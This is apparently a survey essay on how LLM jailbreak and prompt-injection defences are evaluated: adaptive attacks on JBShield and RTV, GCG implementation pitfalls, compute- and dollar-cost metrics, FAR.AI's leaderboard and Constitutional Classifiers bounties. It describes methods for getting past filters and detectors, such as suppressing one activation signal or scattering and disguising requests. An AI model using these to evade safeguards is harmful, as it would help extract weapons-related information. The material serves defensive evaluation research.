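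Other researchers have retested some of the same defences and found smaller gaps between stored and adaptive attacks. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), stored attacks had low success rates against PIGuard, MELON and Meta-SecAlign, while adaptive attacks had rates of up to 50.0%. The researchers ran the stored attacks on 420 cases but the adaptive ones on only 40, which they had selected as vulnerable, because running every adaptive attack on all the cases would have cost too much. Selecting vulnerable cases probably raises the adaptive rates, and with 40 cases the 95% margin of error around 50% is about 15 percentage points.

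Developers of new defences now often test them with an adapted attack of their own. *MINE* (2026) presents a filter that removes suspicious passages from documents, and tests it against one attack designed with full knowledge of its algorithm. The attack succeeded 4.8% of the time on one set of documents and 23.2% on another. This test is more informative than a stored test, but it covers only one way of attacking the filter, which the filter's own developers devised.

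### How a flawed test flatters a defence

Mistakes in an attack make a defence look stronger than it is, and they are easy to miss because an attack that fails through a mistake looks much like one that the defence stopped. Chen and colleagues measured the effect of such mistakes. Their attack repeatedly tries small changes to some text added to the request and keeps the change that brings the complete defended system closest to complying. They ran it on Llama 3 (8B) behind a perplexity filter, using 50 requests and three runs, then removed or changed one feature of the attack at a time.

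| Version of the attack | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Mean success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, up to 100 steps | 90% | 88% | 86% | 88.0% |
| Ignores the filter while searching | 2% | 0% | 22% | 8.0% |
| Encodes text inconsistently | 16% | 4% | 8% | 9.3% |
| Starts from scratch on each request | 46% | 32% | 30% | 36.0% |
| Uses gradients to choose changes | 42% | 82% | 4% | 42.7% |
| Complete, up to 500 steps | 98% | 100% | 100% | 99.3% |

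An attack that ignores a system's filter may find text that would work on the model alone but that the filter blocks. Encoding can cause a subtler error, because attack software works with tokens, while the finished system receives text and splits it into tokens itself. Even an extra space can change the split, so the model may receive different tokens from those the attack optimised.

A tester who made either mistake would have reported that the system resisted more than 90% of attacks. Under the complete attack, it resisted 12% with 100 steps and less than 1% with 500. The mistaken figures would still be valid upper bounds on robustness, but too loose to be useful.

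The same gradient-based attack on the same requests succeeded 82% of the time in one run and 4% in another, so a tester who ran it only once could have judged the defence either weak or strong. Randomised defences can look stronger than they are even when the tester makes no mistake.

### Sanity checks from image research

Researchers who tested image classifiers developed simple checks to catch faulty attacks. A larger budget must never make an attack less successful, and an attack with no limit on changes must always succeed. If the attacker may alter every pixel, it can replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, and the classifier should then answer "dog". When an unlimited attack fails, either the attack has a bug or the defence is obstructing the search.

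Schwinn and colleagues argue that these checks work poorly for language models. Jailbreakers can already change the input almost without limit, yet automated attacks often failed even against undefended models. If an unlimited attack fails, the reason might therefore be only that the search was weak, so the check can no longer identify a specific fault.

The budget check still applies, and the results of Chen and colleagues pass it, since success rose from 88.0% to 99.3% with more steps. But the check is often weak. If a tester counts a request as broken as soon as any attempt succeeds, continuing the same run can never lower the success rate, so a badly designed attack would pass too.

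A more useful check is to run the attack on the same model without the defence. If the attack often fails there, its failures against the defended model are weak evidence that the defence works. The search used by Nasr and colleagues succeeded in only 75% of cases against undefended GPT-5 Mini, so some of its failures against Spotlighting may be due to the limits of the search.

An attacker who knows the defence can still use a standard attack, so an adapted attack should do at least as well as the standard one. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which the adapted attack did worse. The test was of Progent, which checks every tool call against a policy outside the model. A standard attack succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. The adapted attack, which tried to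 trick the model that writes Progent's policy, succeeded 2.6% of the time.

These figures are averages over three applications. The adapted attack succeeded slightly more often than the standard one in the banking application (3.7% against 1.9%), but less often in the Slack messaging application (4.2% against 10.8%). Neither attack worked in the third. An attacker who picked the better attack for each application would have averaged 4.8%. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that wording aimed at the policy writer made the agent less likely to obey, and they acknowledge that the low figure may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence. They tested one small model, which completed fewer ordinary tasks with Progent (27.1%) than without it (45.2%).

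### JBShield broken, rebuilt and retested

JBShield monitors a model's activations for two signals, one typical of harmful topics and one typical of jailbreaks. It flags a prompt only if both signals exceed their thresholds. Its developers reported a 0% success rate on Llama 3 (8B) for attacks based on GCG, including a version they had modified to target JBShield. They did not describe that version in detail, and its code was not public when Derya and Sunar (2026) re-examined the defence in *Revisiting JBShield*.

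JBShield flags a prompt only when both signals are active, so an attacker needs to suppress only one. Derya and Sunar began with an attack that weakened the model's tendency to refuse but did not target the detector. JBShield caught nearly all of its prompts, and the attack succeeded on only 6 of 100 HarmBench requests. They then targeted the detector alone, and finally both together. The combined attack kept the harmful-topic signal below its threshold, while the jailbreak signal stayed active every time.

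The reported success rates are 50.0% for the best attack on the detector alone and 53.4% for the combined attack. These percentages count only the requests for which the search produced a finished prompt, which was 94 for the first attack and 88 for the second. Each attack therefore succeeded on 47 of the original 100 requests. JBShield is clearly broken either way, but the combined attack did no better in this comparison than the attack on the detector alone. JBShield also has a second stage that adjusts the activations of suspicious prompts, and with it in place the combined attack still succeeded on 27 of the 100 requests.

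Derya and Sunar then built a replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). It measures the refusal signal at three depths in the network and at five token positions, and flags any prompt whose pattern resembles neither an ordinary harmless request nor an ordinary harmful one. It leaves the model to refuse ordinary harmful requests. At a setting meant to flag about 5% of ordinary prompts, RTV caught all 164 prompts that the combined attack had produced.

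That is a stored-attack result, since the prompts targeted JBShield. The researchers therefore designed new attacks with full knowledge of RTV, and the best of these succeeded on 7% of requests. The attacks could usually make the model comply, but this changed the pattern that RTV measures, which is a plausible reason to expect RTV to be harder to beat than JBShield. Testing RTV with adapted attacks is better practice than stopping at the 164 old prompts.

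The paper also says that attacking RTV takes 13 times as many search steps as attacking JBShield. The averages were 514.5 and 39.6 steps, with a limit of 600. Most attempts on RTV reached the limit, so the ratio largely depends on the limit the researchers chose. The successful attacks on RTV took only 181 steps on average, which suggests that a longer search might not find many more, but the researchers did not run one.

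An attacker who knows how RTV works might not use these methods, because the rewording attack PAIR is an obvious alternative. RTV detected only 58% of PAIR prompts, compared with 77% for JBShield, though not every undetected prompt will get a harmful answer. The 7% applies only to attackers who add text to the end of an unchanged request, and RTV's own designers measured it on a single model.

### When a tester can stop

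An attack may fail only because the attacker is weak. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the attacker's strength matters, using 16 AI agents that share notes and search together for a successful injection. In each of 100 scenarios, the agents try to make the target model call a harmless but irrelevant tool, so the model cannot pass merely by recognising a dangerous action. The researchers switched off the protections outside the Gemini models, so the results do not measure the robustness of Google's finished products.

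Tests that use only weaker models as attackers can miss failures. Gemini 4 Argon resisted every attack when the attackers were three weaker models with 150 queries per scenario. It resisted 87% of attacks when Gemini 4 Argon itself was the attacker, and 66% when that attacker could use its full budget of 320 queries.

Testers could stop searching when extra queries no longer help. Nasr and colleagues found that their search usually levelled off after 100 to 200 queries. But the stronger attacker in the later study raised its success rate from 13% at 150 queries to 34% at 320, so a plateau may reflect only the limits of one search method.

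The number of queries doesn't fully describe an attacker's budget. When Gemini 4 Argon attacked the smaller Gemini 3.8 Flash with a fixed list of strategies and 150 queries per scenario, the target resisted 34% of attacks. When the attacker started with no strategies but could save what worked in one scenario for use in the next, the target resisted 5%. A test that treats each case separately may therefore underestimate an attacker who learns over weeks.

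Testers can't simply rerun the strongest known attack. Kurakin and colleagues note that most researchers, fearing misuse, don't release their attack code or attacking models. They could reproduce only one adaptive attack from public code, and it succeeded in 2 of 80 cases. Their own method, which used a different attacking model and a modest 25 queries per case, succeeded in 6. Narisetty and colleagues add that no standard adaptive test exists for defences that work outside the model, so each team chooses its own attacks and decides when it has tried hard enough.

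Resources also determine who can carry out such tests. Schwinn and colleagues predicted in early 2025 that outsiders, who had broken image defences, would seldom break language model defences because doing so would take too much time and computation. Later that year, Nasr and colleagues broke 12 defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*, but they had access to leading laboratories and a prize fund. Most published defences will never face that much effort. Nasr and colleagues also gave their attackers plenty of computation, since they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much computation it would take. The next section considers whether the computation an attack needs should count.

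Even a very long run of failed attacks may not bound a defence's failure rate. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that tried to extract secrets from nine configurations of a system over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked. A filter in ordinary application code, which checked each reply before the user received it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. The rule of three cannot be used to put the filter's failure rate below 0.02%, because it assumes independent attempts and the attacker built each attempt on earlier ones. The stronger argument for the filter is that its code does not follow instructions, so an attacker would have to find a form of the secret that the code doesn't detect.

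## Measuring the attacker's cost

Suppose a tester asks two models for a libellous article about a politician. The first writes it on the first attempt, and the second refuses nine times before complying on the tenth. A test that allows ten attempts gives both models an attack success rate of 100%, although the second took ten times as many attempts to break. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Risk Under Pressure* to argue that testers should measure how much effort an attack takes as well as how often it succeeds.

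The idea comes from older branches of computer security, where a system's work factor is the effort, usually computation, needed to break it. A 128-bit encryption key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. Anyone can in principle try them all, but no existing computer could finish, so cryptographers regard such a key as safe from guessing. Ehghaghi and colleagues want to apply the same reasoning to language models. Real attackers have limited budgets and choose the attack with the best return, so making attacks expensive could protect a system as effectively as making them fail.

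### Counting computation

The number of attempts is a poor measure of cost because some attempts need far more computation than others. Ehghaghi and colleagues instead count floating-point operations (FLOPs), single arithmetic steps such as an addition. Running a model with *N* parameters on *L* tokens takes about 2*NL* FLOPs, and calculating a gradient adds about another 4*NL*.

They add up the computation used by every model in one step of an attack. JailBroken, the simplest of their three attacks, puts the request into a ready-made template, so each step needs one reply from the target model and one verdict from the judge. PAIR also runs a model that rewords the request. GCG calculates a gradient and tries 128 small changes to its attack string before the target model generates a reply.

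For a target with 7 billion parameters and a 100-token prompt, the search in one GCG step takes about 131 × 2 × 7 billion × 100 FLOPs, or 183 teraFLOPs (trillion FLOPs). The 131 is the 128 trial runs plus an allowance of 3 for the gradient. Generating a 250-token reply takes only 3.5 teraFLOPs. A test that allows each attack ten attempts therefore gives GCG far more computation than JailBroken.

To draw a risk-compute curve, the tester runs the attack on every request and stops each run when it succeeds. The curve plots the share of requests broken so far against the average computation used per request. Suppose each step takes 10 teraFLOPs, and an attack breaks 30 of 100 requests in the first step and 25 more in the second. The attack runs the first step on all 100 requests but the second on only the 70 still unbroken, so the average computation after two steps is 17 teraFLOPs per request.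 The curve passes through 30% at 10 teraFLOPs and 55% at 17.

Ehghaghi and colleagues summarise each curve with two numbers. One, the compute to 50% risk, is the average compute used when the attack has first broken at least half the requests. In the example, it is 17 teraFLOPs. If the attack doesn't break half the requests within its budget, the value is infinite.

The other number, average efficiency, is meant to measure how much risk the attacker gains per unit of computation over the whole curve. It can distinguish between attacks that both fall short of 50%. In one case, neither GCG nor PAIR broke half the requests, but PAIR's average efficiency was seven times GCG's. The paper defines average efficiency as the area under the curve divided by the total computation, which gives the curve's average height, a number between 0 and 1. The published results are in risk per teraFLOP, so the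 paper must have calculated them differently.

### Results for ten models

The study covered ten open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows the compute needed to reach 50% risk, in teraFLOPs, for six of them on HarmBench requests.

| Model | GCG | PAIR | JailBroken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (0.5B) | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 |
| Tulu 3 (8B), after supervised fine-tuning | not reached | not reached | 52.4 |
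| Tulu 3 (8B), after all training | 503.6 | 72.4 | 25.7 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | not reached | 31.3 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3 (4B), extra safety training | 189.0 | 44.8 | 24.5 |

Between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models, the computation needed to break the model rose 20-fold with GCG but only 2.8-fold with JailBroken. An attacker who can choose would use JailBroken, so the larger model is only 2.8 times as hard to break by this measure. Most of the 20-fold rise comes from the computation for each GCG search step, which grows in proportion to the number of parameters. The largest model has about 15 times as many parameters as the smallest.

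More training sometimes lowered the cost of attacking a model. Tulu 3 was hardest to break after supervised fine-tuning, in which it learned from example answers. Two later stages of training halved the cost of JailBroken and raised its success rate within ten steps from 50% to 90%. For Qwen3, extra safety training raised the cost of PAIR but lowered that of GCG. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest this happened because the training used attacks written in ordinary language, while GCG produces strings unlike anything in the training data. For the safety-trained model, the cost of JailBroken varied about fivefold between categories of harm, from highest for harassment to lowest for cybercrime.

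An attacker can also save computation by searching on a small model and using the result against a larger one, but this method is limited. GCG strings developed on the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 succeeded on 15% of requests against the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, and more searching hardly raised that figure.

The comparisons are more useful than the absolute numbers. The judge has 8 billion parameters and reads at least about 1,800 tokens per verdict, so by the paper's formula one verdict takes at least 29 teraFLOPs. Several totals in the table are lower than that, so they cannot include all of the judge's compute. Including it would probably narrow the gap between small and large models under JailBroken, because the judge uses the same amount of compute whatever the target.

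"Not reached" means only that ten steps were not enough. Nasr and colleagues note that GCG normally runs for 500 steps with 512 queries per step. Ehghaghi and colleagues used about 0.5% of the usual number of queries. They did not adapt any attack to a particular defence, and expect that doing so would lower the costs.

All these attacks take very little computation by the standards of cryptography. On one data-centre GPU, the GCG runs took 3 to 10 hours for 200 requests, or one to three minutes per request. JailBroken and PAIR took less than 20 seconds per request.

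### Cost relative to an undefended model

A developer may care less about the total cost of an attack than about how much a defence adds to it. Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, propose a Defense Robustness Index for this. They first calculate the cost per successful jailbreak,

*ĉ* = *b* / ASR,

where *b* is the attacker's average effort per request, including requests on which the attack fails. The index is *ĉ* with the defence divided by *ĉ* without it. If an attack on an undefended model takes 4 turns of conversation on average and succeeds 80% of the time, each success costs 5 turns. If a defence raises the average to 8 turns and lowers the success rate to 20%, each success costs 40 turns and the index is 8.

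The TRACE defence trains a model to look for signs of manipulation across a whole conversation before it replies. Miah and colleagues tested it on Llama 3.1 (8B) with seven attacks that spread a request over several turns or attempts. The index ranged from 3.1 to 121.9.

The highest index, for the attack ICON, depends on very few successes. ICON broke the undefended model on 104 of 120 requests and the defended model on only 2. The fall in success rate accounts for a factor of 52 in the index, and longer attacks account for the remaining factor of about 2.3. One more success against the defended model would have lowered the index to about 81, one fewer would have raised it to about 244, and none would have made it infinite.

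The index is also a poor guide to which attack an attacker would choose. Miah and colleagues measure effort in turns for some attacks and in independent attempts or rounds of search for others, so an attack with a higher index may still take the least effort to run. A defence's index can also vary widely between attacks. One rival defence in the study scored 31.3 against ICON but 1.1 against an attack called Chain-of-Attacks, so an attacker could avoid almost all the extra effort by switching. None of the seven attacks targeted the way TRACE works, although its designers acknowledge that an attacker who knew its list of warning signs could try to avoid them.

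### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard estimates the dollar cost of finding a universal jailbreak for a commercial model, using the 75% threshold mentioned earlier.

Timm and colleagues built their attacks from 67 components, mostly adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. Twenty-three can carry a harmful request on their own. The others add supporting context, transform the text or send a fixed follow-up message. The components have more than 100 million valid combinations. The researchers drew 1,000 at random, and one experienced red-teamer chose another 500.

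The test set had 360 requests, divided equally between chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Half asked for technical information that is harmful whatever the stated purpose, and half stated a harmful aim openly. Running every attack on every request against four models would have taken more than 2 million prompts, so the researchers used three stages:

| Stage | Requests per domain | Successes needed |
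|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 (50%) |
| 2 | 24 new ones | 12 (50%) |
| 3 | all 72 | 54 (75%) |

An attack passes or fails separately for each model and domain. The first stage uses 240,000 prompts and rejects most weak attacks. If results on different requests are independent, an attack with a true success rate of 75% passes this stage about 97% of the time, and one with a rate of 10% passes about 0.5% of the time. FAR.AI's graders miss some real successes (see the section on judging), so the actual pass rates are somewhat lower.

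In the table, an attack is universal if it passed all three stages in at least one domain. The last column gives the amount spent on the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found, or a statistical bound if the search found none.

| Model | Found among 1,000 random attacks | Found among 500 expert attacks | Cost per jailbreak, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
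| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |

Expertise made attacks much more likely to be universal. About 6% of random attacks were universal against Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of those the expert chose. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were about 2% and 46%. The expert mostly exploited the same weaknesses as the random attacks, but more efficiently. Across the ten combinations of these two models and five domains, the average success rates of random and expert attacks had a rank correlation of 0.93, so the combinations most vulnerable to random attacks were usually also the most vulnerable to the expert's.

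Repeating the unmodified requests achieved little. Timm and colleagues sent each one ten times and counted it as a success if any reply was harmful. Grok 4.5 complied with 15 of the 360 requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol with one each, and Claude Fable 5 with none. The successful jailbreaks therefore did much more than give the model extra chances to fail, unlike some of the published attacks discussed earlier.

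*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI's launch announcement, overstates the result when it describes $58 as enough to develop an attack that extracted harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every domain. A jailbreak needed to be universal in only one domain to count, and the full report records no universal jailbreak in biology for Grok 4.5, even among the expert attacks.

These results date from June and July 2026. FAR.AI plans to update the leaderboard as developers release new models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers some newer models, but it measures the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards. In November 2026 it put this chance at 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra in tests on chemical weapons. These percentages cannot be converted to FAR.AI's dollar figures, because they do not measure how much an attacker would have to spend to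 find a reusable attack.

### The dollar formula

Dividing total spending by the number of jailbreaks found gives an average price for a large batch, but an attacker may need only one. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimate what a careful attacker would spend to find the first. This attacker takes candidate attacks in random order, tries each on a few requests and tests it thoroughly only if it does well. The expected cost is

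cost = *c* × [*K*₁ + *s*(*K* − *K*₁)] × (*n* / *W*) × *D*,

where

- *c* is the average price of one attempt
- *K*₁ is the number of requests in the first screening, 8 by default
- *K* is the number needed to confirm that an attack is universal, 103 by default
- *s* is the share of candidates that pass the screening
- *n* is the number of candidates
- *W* is their total weight, roughly the number expected to pass both tests
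- *D* is a correction for successful attacks that resemble one another.

The figure of 103 comes from a standard sample-size calculation. It is the smallest sample that gives a 5% chance of wrongly accepting an attack that works on 75% of requests and an 80% chance of correctly accepting one that works on 85%.

Each candidate's weight is the estimated probability that it would pass both the screening and the confirmation. With the default settings, an attack that worked on 80% of requests has a weight above 0.9, while one that worked on 70% has a weight below 0.02.

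Suppose an attempt costs $0.02, 5% of candidates pass the screening, and 1,000 candidates have a total weight of 10. Screening takes 8 attempts per candidate, and each candidate that passes needs another 95, so the average is 8 + 0.05 × 95 = 12.75 attempts, or $0.255. The attacker expects to go through 1,000 / 10 = 100 candidates, which costs $25.50. If the redundancy correction is 2, the final estimate is $51. Without the screening, every candidate would need 103 attempts and the estimate would be $412.

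The redundancy correction, which raises the estimated cost when the components of successful attacks overlap, is hard to justify as part of the attacker's cost. If 10 of 1,000 candidates work and the attacker tries them in random order, the expected number of trials is the same whether the ten are near-copies or completely different. This conflicts with Timm and colleagues' argument that ten variations on one idea are harder to find than ten separate ideas. Overlap matters more to the defender, who may be able to block ten similar attacks with one fix. In the example, $25.50 is the better estimate of what the attacker would spend.

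The formula gives higher prices than the simple average:

| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 |
| Biological | more than $14,200 | more than $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 |

Grok 4.5 is cheaper to break than Gemini 3.1 Pro by both methods, but the two methods give different weakest domains for Grok. Of the four domains in which FAR.AI found jailbreaks, cyber is the cheapest by the simple average, at $24 per jailbreak, but the most expensive by the formula. The redundancy correction might explain this if the cyber jailbreaks were unusually similar.

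The dollar amounts also depend heavily on the settings. When Timm and colleagues varied the number of screening requests from 0 to 30, the typical estimate ranged from $122 to $925 for Grok 4.5 and from $285 to $3,300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the order of the models never changed. Oddly, raising the threshold for a universal jailbreak above 75% lowers the estimated cost, even though attacks that meet a higher standard must be rarer. The formula requires fewer confirming samples at higher thresholds, which saves more than the longer search adds.

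### What "more than $14,200" means

If no candidate is universal, the total weight *W* is close to zero and the formula gives an infinite cost. Timm and colleagues avoid this by setting *W* to about 3, using the rule of three from the section on random sampling. If none of 1,000 randomly drawn attacks is universal, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 attacks in the same pool are universal. An attacker who draws from that pool would need more than about 333 candidates on average to find a universal one.

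This is a bound on average spending, but the report describes it as the least an attacker would have to spend. A lucky attacker could succeed on the first draw. If exactly 3 attacks in 1,000 worked, an attacker would have about a 10% chance of finding one for a tenth of the average cost.

The $14,200 figure is hard to interpret because it is the same for every model and domain with no universal jailbreak, whether or not the attacker uses the screening. The formula should give a smaller bound for a model with cheaper queries, and a much smaller one for an attacker who screens. The figure therefore seems to be a common ceiling rather than a separate estimate for each model.

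FAR.AI's claim that costs vary more than a hundredfold depends on this ceiling. The counts support a smaller but still large difference. Among random attacks, 6.3% were universal against Grok 4.5, while the upper bound for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is about 0.3%, so the rates differ by a factor of at least about 20.

The bound also holds only for this pool of static attacks, which do not change in response to the target's replies. Timm and colleagues left out methods that search against a live model, including GCG, because running them on so many requests would have cost too much. They acknowledge that such methods can be especially effective against the most robust models, on which static attacks stop making progress. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's Adam Gleave says the test is deliberately not the hardest possible. An adaptive attack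 might cost much more per query and still find a universal jailbreak for less than $14,200, or find one where the static pool contains none.

### The Minimal Standard

FAR.AI also uses its attacks to set a pass mark, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet it, a developer must deploy reasonable, up-to-date safeguards against the listed types of jailbreak, so that no known or easily discovered example reliably produces usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. In the July tests, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not meet the standard, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had no failures.

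The argument for this level is that other companies have already reached it. Timm and colleagues say that developers can meet the standard with publicly described defences already in commercial use, such as filters on requests and replies, and monitors of the model's reasoning. They do not claim that a model that meets the standard is secure. FAR.AI suggests that governments could buy only models that meet the standard.

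A failure is strong evidence because it comes with a working attack, while a pass is weaker evidence and may become weaker still as developers learn the test. FAR.AI responsibly shared an unredacted report with the companies before publication so that they could improve their safeguards, but a developer could now block the 67 components without becoming much more robust to other attacks. FAR.AI plans to revise the standard as attacks and defences change, which would help if the revisions include attacks that developers have not seen.

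A pass mark also doesn't show how close an attack came to the threshold. An attack counts as universal if it succeeds on 54 of 72 requests, but not if it succeeds on 53. Someone who needs an answer to one particular question may not care about that difference, and has no reason to collect 103 confirming samples.

### Does a high price make a system secure?

FAR.AI's price covers the search for a jailbreak, which someone has to pay for only once. If a search costs $14,200 and the finder shares the result with 1,000 people, that works out at $14.20 each, plus the price of their own queries. Providers can block a jailbreak once it circulates, so Timm and colleagues expect exact copies of public prompts to work less well. But they expect the underlying methods to keep working when reworded, and they built most of their attacks by rewording them. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability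 gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a proposal from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to grade jailbreaks partly by how easy they are to deploy. A jailbreak that took months to find could still score as very easy to deploy if using it only means pasting in text.

Nasr and colleagues do not consider a defence secure just because breaking it takes a moderate amount of computation. They accept that many systems are safe only because breaking them would take more computation than current technology can provide. But they would not count a language model defence among these systems if a cluster of ordinary GPUs could beat it in 24 hours.

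Adding one bit to an encryption key doubles the work of trying every key and adds almost no work for the defender. Language model defences lack this advantage. TRACE multiplied the cost of a successful attack by between 3 and 122, but it added an average of 251 tokens of reasoning to each turn of a harmless conversation. The defender has to generate extra tokens for every user, while the attacker faces the higher cost only when attacking.

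The case for measuring cost anyway is that a high cost can deter attackers. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that a weakness matters in practice only if exploiting it costs less than it is worth to the attacker. A fraudster who expects to make $50 from a jailbreak will not spend $581 to find one. By the same reasoning, a group that wants to build a chemical weapon might pay $14,200. That price could deter much petty fraud, but it offers little protection in the domains that FAR.AI tests, where attackers may want mass casualties more than money.

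Both positions are reasonable because they address different questions. Nasr and colleagues ask whether a well-funded attacker can break the defence, and such an attacker can if the attack costs thousands of dollars. A developer who wants to know how many people will try, or which of two defences to buy, needs the price. Anyone who bases a robustness claim on cost should therefore name the attackers the defence is meant to deter and estimate what success is worth to them.

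Query fees are only part of that cost. Timm and colleagues assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, and do not count labour or the risk that the provider will notice and close the account. For well-defended models, skilled labour may be the larger expense. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on work at the UK AI Security Institute, Davies reports that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. Query prices can also change for reasons unrelated to security. If a provider doubled its prices, FAR.AI's formula would double the estimated cost of breaking that provider's model, even though the safeguards had not changed.

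FAR.AI expects attackers to try other models when one refuses, so the cost of getting dangerous help depends on the cheapest capable model they can reach. As long as universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 cost about $58 each, raising the cost of jailbreaking another model above $14,200 mainly prevents misuse that Grok 4.5 can't assist.

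## Expert red teams, public competitions and deployed systems

Query fees don't include the labour of the people who design attacks. Some testers measure this labour by inviting people to attack a system, paying them for success, and recording how long they work and what they find. A bug bounty does this with outsiders, who earn a reward for each working attack they report. The results depend on who takes part, how much they can earn and what counts as success, as well as on the defence.

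### A bounty on the first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are two filters trained on examples that a language model writes from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden topics. One filter checks the prompt, and the other checks the reply during generation and can cut it off partway.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a bounty programme for jailbreaking an early prototype. Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 of those invited actively participated. The organisers explained the system's design and asked for a single jailbreak that would get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer passed if its score against a list of expected details was at least half that of an unrestricted model's answer. A report could earn up to $15,000, and for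 most of the programme participants could resubmit once after learning which answers had passed.

None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions, and nine answered more than six. When the graders required as much detail as an unrestricted model gives, no report answered more than five. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants worked 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417. They calibrated this figure using participants' own estimates, which they acknowledge may make it too high.

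The finding that nobody had a universal jailbreak depends on requiring a jailbreak to answer all ten questions. A report with eight answers would meet FAR.AI's 75% threshold, although the two tests grade answers differently. However, some of the highest-scoring reports were weaker than their scores suggest, because participants had reworded the questions until they were nearly harmless or obtained replies that gained points by being very long. Sharma and colleagues conclude that participants had mostly beaten the grading rather than the filters.

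One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but it relied on a software fault that let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply. Sharma and colleagues do not count it against the classifiers. That is fair when judging the classifiers, but a real attacker could have exploited the fault just as they could a weakness in the classifiers.

The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it too strict for Anthropic to release. The paper's better-known figures, 0.38 percentage points more refusals and 23.7% more computation, are for a later version that covered only chemical weapons. With the bounty's broader list of topics, the improved filters refused about 1.74% of traffic. In automated tests, the chemical-weapons version blocked 95% of a prepared set of jailbreaks, compared with 14% for the model alone. The bounty participants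 never attacked that version, so their thousands of hours of testing are evidence only about the prototype.

### The later versions

Further testing exposed two weaknesses in this design. Attackers could scatter the parts of a request through a longer text, or have the model reply in disguised wording that a filter without access to the prompt would classify as harmless. Both methods reduce the quality of the model's answers. One attack of this kind cut Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test from 74.2% to 49%, and another cut it to 32.3%.

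*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) compares the old design with three successors. The first is an "exchange" filter, which reads the reply together with the prompt. The second, a two-stage version, screens every exchange with a filter that uses little compute and sends only suspicious ones to a stronger filter. The third, the production version, replaces the first-stage filter with a simple calculation on the guarded model's activations, which adds almost no compute.

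The bounties for these systems paid up to $25,000 or $35,000 and used eight questions. Cunningham and colleagues call an attack high-risk if it gets answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail an unrestricted model would give. In the table, a universal attack means one that gets answers to all eight.

| System | Queries | High-risk attacks | Universal attacks | Computation (old design = 100) | Refusals in live traffic |
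|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old design | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange filter | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Production | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The production version needs much less computation than the old design. If the old design still adds about 24% to the computation needed to run the model, the production version adds less than 1%. In a like-for-like comparison, refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073% with Cunningham and colleagues' own copy of the old design to 0.05% with the production version. Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% with the 0.38% from the 2025 paper, which makes the fall look larger.

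The tests suggest that the production version is more robust than the old design, but the evidence is weak. If the two were equally robust, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 high-risk attacks on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The three newer systems together had 8 high-risk attacks in 993,000 queries, less than half the old rate, which is better evidence that reading the prompt and reply together helps. But the systems also guarded different Claude models, and for the last two systems Anthropic replaced half the questions, changed the rewards and gave participants sample questions with their marking schemes. The samples should have made attacks easier to develop, which counts in favour of the newer systems.

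The one high-risk attack on the production version took 30 hours to find, out of an estimated 1,736 hours of work. Cunningham and colleagues note that this is the longest time to a first discovery of the four systems. But the shortest of 13 discovery times will usually be shorter than a single discovery time, so the comparison favours the system with the fewest discoveries.

### Why a quiet bounty is weak evidence

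The bounty on the two-stage system produced no universal jailbreak in 569,000 queries, but this did not prove that none existed. Cunningham and colleagues state in a footnote that experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the same system, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

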